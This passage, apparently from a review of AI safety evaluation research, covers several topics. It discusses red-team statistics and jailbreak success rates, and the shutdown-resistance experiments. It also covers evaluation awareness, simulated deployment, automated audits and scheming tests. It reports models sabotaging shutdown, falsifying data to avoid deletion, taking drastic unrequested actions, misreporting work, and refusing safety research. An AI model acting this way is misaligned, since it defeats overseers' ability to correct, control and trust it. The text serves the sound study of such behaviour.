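| 10 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
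| 1 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

Kaur rejects the conclusion that such tests are worthless. If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, while a single failure shifts them towards the higher rate by about 1.5. For even rarer failures, a clean run changes almost nothing and one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. One reproducible failure is therefore better evidence than a clean run when the failure is rare, as many of the failures that people worry about most are.

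The 3/*n* bound assumes independent trials, and red teams can easily overcount them. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Test sets also contain many variations on the same request. With 25 variations of each request and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1%.

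The bound also covers only inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular test set with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Without some further assumption that links the two, no number of clean tests on such prompts can limit the failure rate in ordinary use. (The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection to check this against.)

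A skilled campaign can provide far more evidence than a long list of prompts. If it would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failure to break the model shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine. If it would instead break the acceptable model 85% of the time, the factor drops to 1.5. A team can estimate how often a campaign would break an unsafe model only by running it on a model known to have the fault, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this rate.

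### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams often publish an attack success rate, and readers use it to rank systems or to decide whether an update made a model safer. The rate is usually the share of harmful requests that eventually succeeded, rather than the share of individual attempts that did. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such rates can be compared only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately.

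Published comparisons can fail the first condition badly. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack method scored 89% against a model and an older method scored 31%, but the comparison used 392 responses to each request for the new method and one for the old. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent another study's requests to an older Llama model 50 times each, with no attack method. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods in the other study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

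Accuracy depends partly on the requests. That study's "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the study's ten requests about politics. Accuracy also depends on the judge that grades the responses. If the true success rate is *a*, and the judge catches a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the other responses, the measured success rate will on average be *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

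In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the responses it should flag and wrongly flags 16% of the others for the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that judge errors can reverse the order of two attacks. A developer who saw the rate go from 46% to 60% after retraining a model would probably blame the training, but the new model might only phrase its answers in a way that makes the judge flag more of them. To rule this out, the developer would have to measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

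### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, gave several models simple maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that asking for another problem would shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 and two other OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. One alarming explanation is that the models had learned to protect themselves, but Palisade said it could not be certain why they interfered.

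Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The model was instructed to finish the maths, which a shutdown would prevent. In the version that warned of a possible shutdown, the reasoning behind every failure to comply cited the need to complete the task or save progress. In 89% of these cases, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The team then varied the set-up and ran each version 1,000 times.

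| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and from o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance.

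Its 7% can't fairly be compared with Palisade's figures, because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, even looking at the files. But the rows of the table can be compared with one another, and they are strong evidence that the instructions made the difference. It is less clear which part of the instructions did so, because the version that first reached 100% both gave shutdown priority and told the model to comply by continuing to ask for problems. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 clean runs are still consistent with resistance in up to 0.3% of cases.

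Palisade had meanwhile tested clearer instructions after commenters raised the same objection. These reduced the interference but often did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs despite an instruction to allow it even if the task was unfinished. DeepMind's team also tried Palisade's instructions and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication with o4-mini, used Palisade's software and found resistance in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with prompts modelled on DeepMind's. For this model at least, the difference between the two groups' results seems to come from the wording of their prompts.

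In Palisade's later study of 13 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad suggests that most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence *against* widespread resistance. In a robot demonstration that Palisade described in February 2026, explicit instructions again made resistance rarer but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

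Palisade also found that every model it tested resisted more when warned that it would never run again. DeepMind's similar warning had no effect, but its instructions had already made the priority clear. Both results would fit a weak tendency towards self-preservation that clear instructions override.

Some critics accepted DeepMind's results but not its explanation. Almost any task is harder to complete after a shutdown, so a model that reasons well about its task has a motive to avoid one, even if it places no value on its own survival. Philosophers call this instrumental reasoning. An explicit instruction may outweigh this motive without removing it, and the motive could still affect behaviour in situations the instruction doesn't cover. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the test showed only a model pursuing the task in its prompt. He argued that the danger is much more manageable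 if developers can set and limit such goals in plain language than if models have lasting goals of their own. The critics gave this distinction less weight, because a model could work out the same motive in every new task. Thorstad argues that even if survival would help an agent achieve one goal, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue survival, because it may have other goals, including respect for what people want.

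The two experiments also support different comparisons. When the same model resists under one set of instructions and complies under another, the instructions are the root cause relative to that comparison. But Palisade gave the same problems and notice to Grok 3 and Claude 4 Opus, and neither ever resisted. Ambiguity can't explain why o3 resisted and they didn't, since all three had the same instructions. The difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models, which neither experiment varied. One commenter suspected the reward signal and rewrote the instructions as rules for scoring points. Under those rules, o3 resisted in none of 100 runs and codex-mini in one. That fits the suspicion, but the new rules were also much clearer, which could explain the result instead.

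### Tests that separate the explanations

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya use Palisade's test as an example of unclear instructions and recommend removing such ambiguity before looking for motives. They did this with a test in which documentation told the model that a high arithmetic score would prevent its deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored suspiciously low in about 60% of runs. This fell to about 4% after they removed a sentence that could suggest the user wanted a low score and made other changes. They attribute the entire drop to confusion. However, the other changes included moving the threat to a less prominent place and marking it as something models would not see, which may also have weakened the motive to score low.

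In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to vary one condition at a time. They gave ten models seven workplace tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or tampering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

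Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' results support both sides of the shutdown dispute. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, as the ambiguity explanation would predict. Blocking the official procedure raised it by 15.7 points, even though the rules still forbade the shortcut. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 points more often if it was useful than if it was useless, as instrumental reasoning would predict. The researchers nevertheless found no evidence of coherent planning against users' intentions.

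UK AISI ran a similar experiment, switching 12 conditions on and off at random across 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. Six of the conditions, such as a conflict between the model's goal and its operators' goals, should matter to a model that acts strategically. The other six included the date and explicit instructions not to misbehave. Each group explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour, although UK AISI warns that a different choice of conditions could have changed the split.

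*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of newer models, looks at failure to comply with a shutdown request, a simpler act than sabotage. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into records of coding work and asked seven models to respond, 63,000 times in all. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol stayed at or below 0.3% on all three, while Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, reached 11.7% on one benchmark. The test would count an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown.

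In earlier runs, where the models could not check the request, Fable 5's rate on that benchmark was 23.0% instead of 0%, and Qwen's was 47.5%. Much of this may have been caution about who was asking. Biyani and colleagues tested agents with a shutdown request that they should have ignored, because it was hidden in data they were reading. Fable 5 stopped in 1 of 32 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26. A red team that tested only genuine requests would have treated Fable 5's caution as a flaw, without seeing that it also protected the model from false requests.

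Doubt about the sender can't explain every refusal. In the tests based on developers' sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. The model put the task first in about a quarter of the non-compliant responses with a recorded reason. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks more like a mistake about the options than resistance.

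## Automated evaluations

Automated evaluations are well suited to ablation, because an investigator can change one element, repeat the test thousands of times and compare the failure rates. However, investigators can find only the causes that somebody varied. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, mostly to compare models. Readers tend to attribute any difference in scores to the models, which is right only if everything else about the test affects all the models equally.

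### Faults in the test

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions on ten models. They treat a score as the result of five stages, in which the benchmark's makers choose the questions and correct answers, write the prompt, set how the model generates its response, extract and score the answer, and combine the scores. They found 15 kinds of fault, spread across all five stages, and some faults alone changed a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

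GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on the SecEval benchmark, which limited responses to five tokens (fragments of text). The service hosting the model did not accept limits below 16, so it rejected every request. The 0.3% came from answer letters that the scoring software happened to find in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. Another benchmark, RedSage-Bench, cut off each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so its responses were cut off before it gave an answer. When the researchers let it finish and removed the reasoning before scoring, its score rose by 85.9 points.

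Some evaluation faults raise a model's score. In a CTI-Bench task about the root causes of software vulnerabilities, the scoring software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the benchmark excluded unreadable answers from the score, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given it 0.2%. With a standardised prompt and scoring method, it scored 70.9%.

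These benchmarks test knowledge and skill, but similar faults could easily distort the results of tests for misbehaviour. A model that returns only empty responses never lies or breaks a rule, so a grader that doesn't check for empty responses would record it as perfectly safe.

Comparing models doesn't remove the problem, because each fault affects some models more than others. After Berriche and colleagues standardised the tests, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On the smallest benchmark, with only 100 questions, all four models with special training in cybersecurity fell three to seven places. Someone reading the original ranking might have credited that training for higher places that were due to the test's format.

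Scoring faults are the easiest to isolate. An investigator can rescore the stored responses with a different rule, and because nothing else changes, any difference in scores comes from the rule. Testing a prompt or a length limit requires new responses, which may also differ by chance.

Correcting a test doesn't always lead to one true score, however. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when software extracted its choice from a written answer, and 86.6% when software compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. Qwen3.6 did better with written answers, by 85.9% to 59.2%. Berriche and colleagues consider neither method generally preferable. The official answers can also be wrong. An automated checker examined 998 questions on which the models' majority answer had raised doubts about the official one, and it confirmed 238 errors. (This was a selection of suspicious questions,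 so the error rate over all questions is probably much lower.)

### Evaluation awareness

A test can also help cause the behaviour that developers want to measure, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the good result won't carry over to real use. Recognising the test can also make a model behave worse, for instance if it takes the scenario for fiction and plays the villain.

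*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of evaluation awareness. A model may become suspicious of the environment, for example when a tool returns implausible results, or of the task itself, because it offers such an unusual opportunity to do harm. In the tests, models worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Another model simulated the users and tools in a close imitation of the coding agent Claude Code.

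To separate the two sources of suspicion, the researchers reran tasks from their own institute's Claude Code records in the simulated environment. They then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. When the simulated transcript came from a sabotage scenario instead, the models identified it much more reliably and often cited the high stakes. So the environment was fairly convincing, and most of the remaining suspicion came from the task. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, since many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet.

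Measured evaluation awareness is much higher when researchers ask a model directly whether it is being tested than when they count only its unprompted mentions of a test. Across the institute's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before acting, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted mentions as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It treats answers to direct questions as closer to an upper bound.

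Neither measure shows that awareness affected behaviour. Souly and colleagues saw models mention a possible test and then continue, often reasoning confidently as if the situation were real. To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, an investigator has to make the test harder to recognise and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid artificial tests by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a user's conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking then checks the response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. They use the share of responses with a given misbehaviour to forecast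 its rate after release.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some to replay and others to check the forecasts. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information. They excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with file attachments, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

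The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit the results. They retrospectively produced similar forecasts for two earlier releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

They compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", messages from real use that had previously led a model to misbehave. These prompts cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist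 content. The prompts had not elicited this content from any of the models, so they gave no direction. Over all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score under the registered scoring rule was slightly worse. The table shows the rates for five of the categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

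| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were excellent, but in the last two rows, assuming no change would have been far more accurate. Williams and colleagues explain the overall result by noting that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and that the simulation is itself biased. The simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

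OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median prediction error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. This error may have occurred because GPT-5.4's users brought different conversations from GPT-5.2's users, or because the simulation differed from the real product.

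To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate responses differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since addressed this. The root cause of the worst forecast therefore seems to have been a fault in the test, much like with the scores in the cybersecurity benchmarks.

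The simulation can also find failures that nobody has thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have revealed it before release. The researchers regard this as limited evidence because they ran the search after the release and it involved only one, relatively common behaviour.

The method's main strength for finding root causes is that two models can answer the same conversations under the same conditions. If one misbehaves more often, some difference between the models explains the gap. Comparing rates in real use before and after a release doesn't support this conclusion. Williams and colleagues found that in the median category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, and OpenAI had also updated system prompts during those periods. But the simulation only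 compares whole models, so it can't show which reward signal or training data made the new model worse.

### How often models recognised a test

The researchers also checked how much the simulated conversations seemed like tests. GPT-5.2 responded to real traffic, simulated traffic and ordinary tests, and separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation came from an evaluation. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it follows its developers' intentions) and for any reasoning about how people would oversee or grade it.

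| Source of the conversation | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

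Reward hacking means obtaining a high score without doing the task as intended. For every group of ordinary tests in the study, the copies of GPT-5.2 chose the label "evaluation" at least 98.9% of the time. They mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. When they occasionally misjudged real conversations, the users were mostly testing ChatGPT informally or wanted help with school assignments.

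Recognising a test does not always distort a model's results. AIME competition problems are easy to recognise as tests, but GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. In the tests for scheming and reward hacking, it did so in most cases, and the monitors more often judged that this reasoning had affected its decisions. Those tests are therefore the hardest to interpret, although they address the failures whose causes developers most want to know.

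Coding agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and online services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. When this model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, earlier tool results and read-only versions of online services, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without this access, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

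Even with better software, replaying ordinary conversations can't reliably measure very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at the scale it used, to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, whereas a red team can look for them directly. The simulation also stops after a single response, so it can miss problems that build up as the user and the new model react to each other. However, preliminary trials with several responses did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

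Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's recent conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues compared the two sources, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat contains few long tasks that use tools, and Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to such tasks. An outside investigator could therefore learn a fair amount about ordinary chat failures from WildChat, but very little about why a coding agent misreports its work.

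### Audits run by models

Developers can also have one model create tests for another. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model receives a short description of a scenario, then plays the user, makes up the results of tool calls and adapts to the tested model's behavior over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic (2026) has run simulations on models from six companies to look for substantial misalignment. Like red teaming, such a search is much better at finding failures than at measuring how common they are.

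An audit of this kind can explore long and unusual situations that a fixed benchmark doesn't contain, but the auditor can also cause the failure. Souly and colleagues saw this when they instructed their auditor to look for misalignment. It sometimes changed an ordinary task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving educational advice. The tested models sometimes refused, and a reader who saw only the refusal rate might have concluded that the models objected to mathematics research.

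When the researchers removed the instructions that put pressure on the auditor, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the early version of Opus 4.5, so the auditor was at most part of the explanation. The research goal had a much larger effect. Both models refused far more often when the work aimed to change safety-related behaviour, such as a model's tendency to preserve itself, than when it had an ordinary goal. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice to help with the institute's real research, so the behaviour was not confined to simulations.

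The judge can also be wrong. It flagged a small number of these transcripts as sabotage, but every one in the sample that people read was a false alarm. The models had usually given reasonable grounds for doing something less than ideal. The researchers' best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri audits more realistic. Before each of the auditor's moves, a copy of the tested model criticised possible versions of the move and picked the one that looked most like real use. They then asked the tested model to compare an audit with a real conversation. Sonnet 4.6 ranked the audit as more realistic in 10% of comparisons before the change and 26% after. For GPT-5.5, the share rose from 1% to 6%. Both are well below the 50% expected if the models couldn't tell audits from real conversations.

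The more realistic audits found different misbehaviour from the original ones. In the original audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic acts that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It acted this way when the auditor presented evidence of wrongdoing, bluntly ordered it to stand down, and gave it no human it could reach. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through internal channels instead. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed, because the realistic audits included longer tasks that gave it more opportunity to do so. Overall scores for concerning behaviour fell for GPT-5.5 and rose for the other three models tested.

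These changes cannot all be attributed to evaluation awareness, because the realistic audits were also longer, subtler and more gradual, and they sometimes strayed from the scenario the researchers had asked for. The comparison shows that audit design affects which failures appear. To isolate the effect of awareness, the researchers would have to keep the situation the same and vary only the signs that it is a test.

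Agreement between two kinds of evaluation can be just as hard to interpret. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often a judge found something wrong with their responses to WildChat conversations. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because WildChat consists largely of short, everyday chats, while Petri's scenarios target deception and other serious misbehaviour. One explanation is that everyday chats indicate how a model will behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll consider the more cautious explanation that common failures, such as hallucination and poor judgement about refusals, dominate both scores. If so, the agreement provides little evidence about serious misbehaviour or its causes.

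### Gram and its investigator

Google DeepMind built its own version of Petri, called Gram, to test whether its Gemini models would sabotage their users' work. DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains that Petri's auditors often nudged the tested model towards misbehaviour, sometimes explicitly. Gram separates runs in which the auditor only simulates the situation and watches from runs in which it tries to provoke sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of the simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them. Since the tested models are the same, the increase is due to the auditor.

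After reading the transcripts, the researchers proposed two main causes. The first is excessive role-play. When Gemini notices that a scenario seems fictional, it tends to go along with the story, and in a test about misaligned AI it may play the misaligned AI. The second is excessive goal-seeking, in which the model pursues its assigned goal and neglects limits that the user expects but hasn't stated. This tendency appears to be stronger in more capable models.

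If role-play causes the failure, it may largely disappear in realistic work, whereas a model that seeks its goals too eagerly could cause damage there too. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that in the Gram study, more realistic environments and fewer nudges reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. That fits the role-play explanation, but the change in nudges alone could have produced much of the effect. One of the DeepMind researchers suspected that role-play and goal-seeking were separate mechanisms but was not confident. The researcher also pointed out that a model unsure whether its situation is real may misjudge how much the unstated limits matter.

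Recognizing a test usually made Gemini act more safely. Sometimes, though, Gemini concluded that the test measured its ability to deceive and that it should pass.

An audit that changes with every turn is a poor basis for an ablation because no two runs are alike. DeepMind therefore built an investigator agent. It first rebuilds a recorded failure as a fixed test with the same system prompt and tools, and adjusts the test until the tested model reliably repeats the behaviour. It then proposes causes and removes them in controlled experiments.

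In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing Gemini itself, and it sometimes acted to preserve itself. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the rate of this sabotage fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing descriptions of the agent as powerful and of its environment as a sandbox (an isolated system for safe testing) reduced it further. If the comparison is the same test without the threat, the sentence was the root cause of nearly all the sabotage. The sentence might have had this effect because Gemini was trying to survive, or because it recognised a familiar plot about an AI facing deletion, and the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

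### Tests in real codebases

In DeepMind's second method, researchers gave Gemini models coding tasks in copies of the company's real alignment research code instead of invented environments. In one task, Gemini reviewed changes to a monitor that detects scheming, including an upgrade to the monitor's underlying model. A model with hidden aims would have a reason to weaken the monitor, for example by finding an excuse to undo the upgrade, while a model simply doing its job would not. The researchers planted no weaknesses in the code, and the tasks themselves rarely made the models suspect they were being tested.

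None of the three Gemini models schemed without added prompts. The researchers then added prompts that encouraged the models to pursue goals or think about their own situation, without giving them a hidden goal. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten prompts. When the researchers also gave this model hidden goals, such as winning legal rights for AI, it schemed more often in every test.

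The last result makes the clean result more informative because it shows that these tests can detect misbehaviour, at least in a model following an unusual prompt. Kaur argued about red teaming that failing to find misbehaviour means little unless the same test can find it in a model known to have the fault. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in training might be more careful than a prompted one, and the tests could miss it.

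### Prompts from real products

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested whether the added prompts in these experiments are too artificial to matter, using passages that encourage initiative and persistence from the system prompts of real AI products. They used four realistic scenarios and ran most versions 100 times. Without added passages, scheming was close to zero, even when the scenario gave the model the strongest incentives. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which falsified data in 3% of runs of a budget scenario after recognising that deleting the model was the cheapest option.

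Passages that the researchers adapted from earlier tests to encourage scheming raised this rate to 91%. Most passages from real products had little effect, but one from Comet, an AI-powered web browser, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%, and the model cited the passage's wording to justify the deception. The researchers then changed other elements of this version.

| Gemini 3 Pro in the budget scenario | Runs with scheming |
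|---|---|
| Threat of deletion, no added passage | 3% |
| Threat of deletion and the Comet passage | 59% |
| The same, without the threat of deletion | 3% |
| The same, but the model's analysis is only one input to the decision | 7% |
| The same, without the tool for editing files | 7% |
| The same, without any tools | 63% |

Removing only the passage, the threat, the model's influence over the decision or the editing tool eliminated most of the scheming. Each is a root cause in the comparison that removes it, and a team that tested only one could easily have mistaken it for the whole explanation. In the row without any tools, however, the scheming returned, which a team that blamed the editing tool would have had trouble explaining. The effect of removing an element can therefore depend on what else is present.

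The models also responded strangely to oversight. In some versions, telling the model that the user would read the spreadsheet later made it scheme more often, although a model calculating its chances of being caught should have become more cautious. The researchers concluded from its reasoning that the reminder had drawn its attention to the opportunity to edit the spreadsheet before the user read it. They think current models' scheming comes more from associations with words in the prompt than from coherent strategic reasoning. The erratic results support this view, though they come mostly from one model with one added passage.

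Even when a prompt triggers a failure, the model may still be at fault. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, a DeepMind researcher argued that a model whose behaviour depends too much on trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, since people will never manage to avoid every such phrase. The researcher added that studying the phrases can still help to show whether a model has consistent aims or misbehaves sporadically. The Comet passage makes the case against blaming only the prompt much stronger, because its writers presumably wanted a more helpful browser and did not intend to cause deception.

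Both views can be right, as in the dispute over shutdown resistance, because they rest on different comparisons. The Comet passage explains why Gemini 3 Pro schemed more often when the passage was added, but not why Gemini still falsified data in 3% of runs without any added passage, when the other models' rates were close to zero.

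## Interpretability and the model's written reasoning

Removing a sentence from a prompt can show that the sentence matters, but not what it changed inside the model. Google DeepMind's budget scenario, for example, did not show whether Gemini was trying to survive or following a familiar plot. Interpretability researchers try to tell such explanations apart by studying the model's internal computations. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading that reasoning takes much less work, but it may not give the same information. The model produces it too, so investigators have to check it like any other output.

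### Probes, features and steering

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers search these activations for patterns.

The simplest tool is a probe. Suppose researchers have recorded activations from many coding sessions and know whether the test command ran in each one. They fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, choosing the weights so that the total is high when the command ran and low when it didn't. If the formula also works on new sessions, the activations contain information about the command, or about something that tends to accompany it, such as a longer session. This could help explain a false report about the tests. If the activations still show that the tests never ran, the model probably hadn't lost track of what happened.

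A probe finds only what researchers decided to look for, but a sparse autoencoder learns patterns without labels. It is a separate network trained to rebuild the model's activations, each time by adding together a few patterns from a very large collection. Researchers name each pattern, called a feature, by reading the texts in which it is most active, so the name is their interpretation. Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge appears in English, in Japanese or in a picture. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, so the features leave out some of what the model computes.

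Probes and features reveal patterns that accompany a behaviour. Such a pattern might cause the behaviour, result from it, or share a cause with it. For example, a feature related to apologies could be active whenever an agent misreports its work, only because those sessions had already gone badly.

Researchers test whether a pattern matters by changing it. In a steering experiment, they replace the activations *h* with *h* + *αv* while the model is running, where *v* is the pattern and *α* is a number they choose. A positive *α* strengthens the pattern and a negative one weakens it. When Anthropic greatly strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude brought the bridge into unrelated conversations and claimed to be the bridge. Steering is a kind of ablation performed inside the model instead of on its prompt.

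Strengthening a pattern in a model's activations can produce results that contradict the pattern's obvious interpretation. Anthropic derived patterns for various emotions in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, by comparing its activations on stories about characters who felt them. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of this work, destructive actions became more common when the patterns for positive emotions were strengthened and less common when those for negative emotions were. Without this experiment, someone who noticed signs of distress during a destructive action might well have concluded that the distress caused it.

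None of these methods can show by itself which training step produced a pattern, because they examine a finished model. The same pattern could have come from the original training text or from a reward applied later in training. To find out which, researchers have to compare copies of the model saved at different stages or retrain it with one step changed.

### Why models hallucinate

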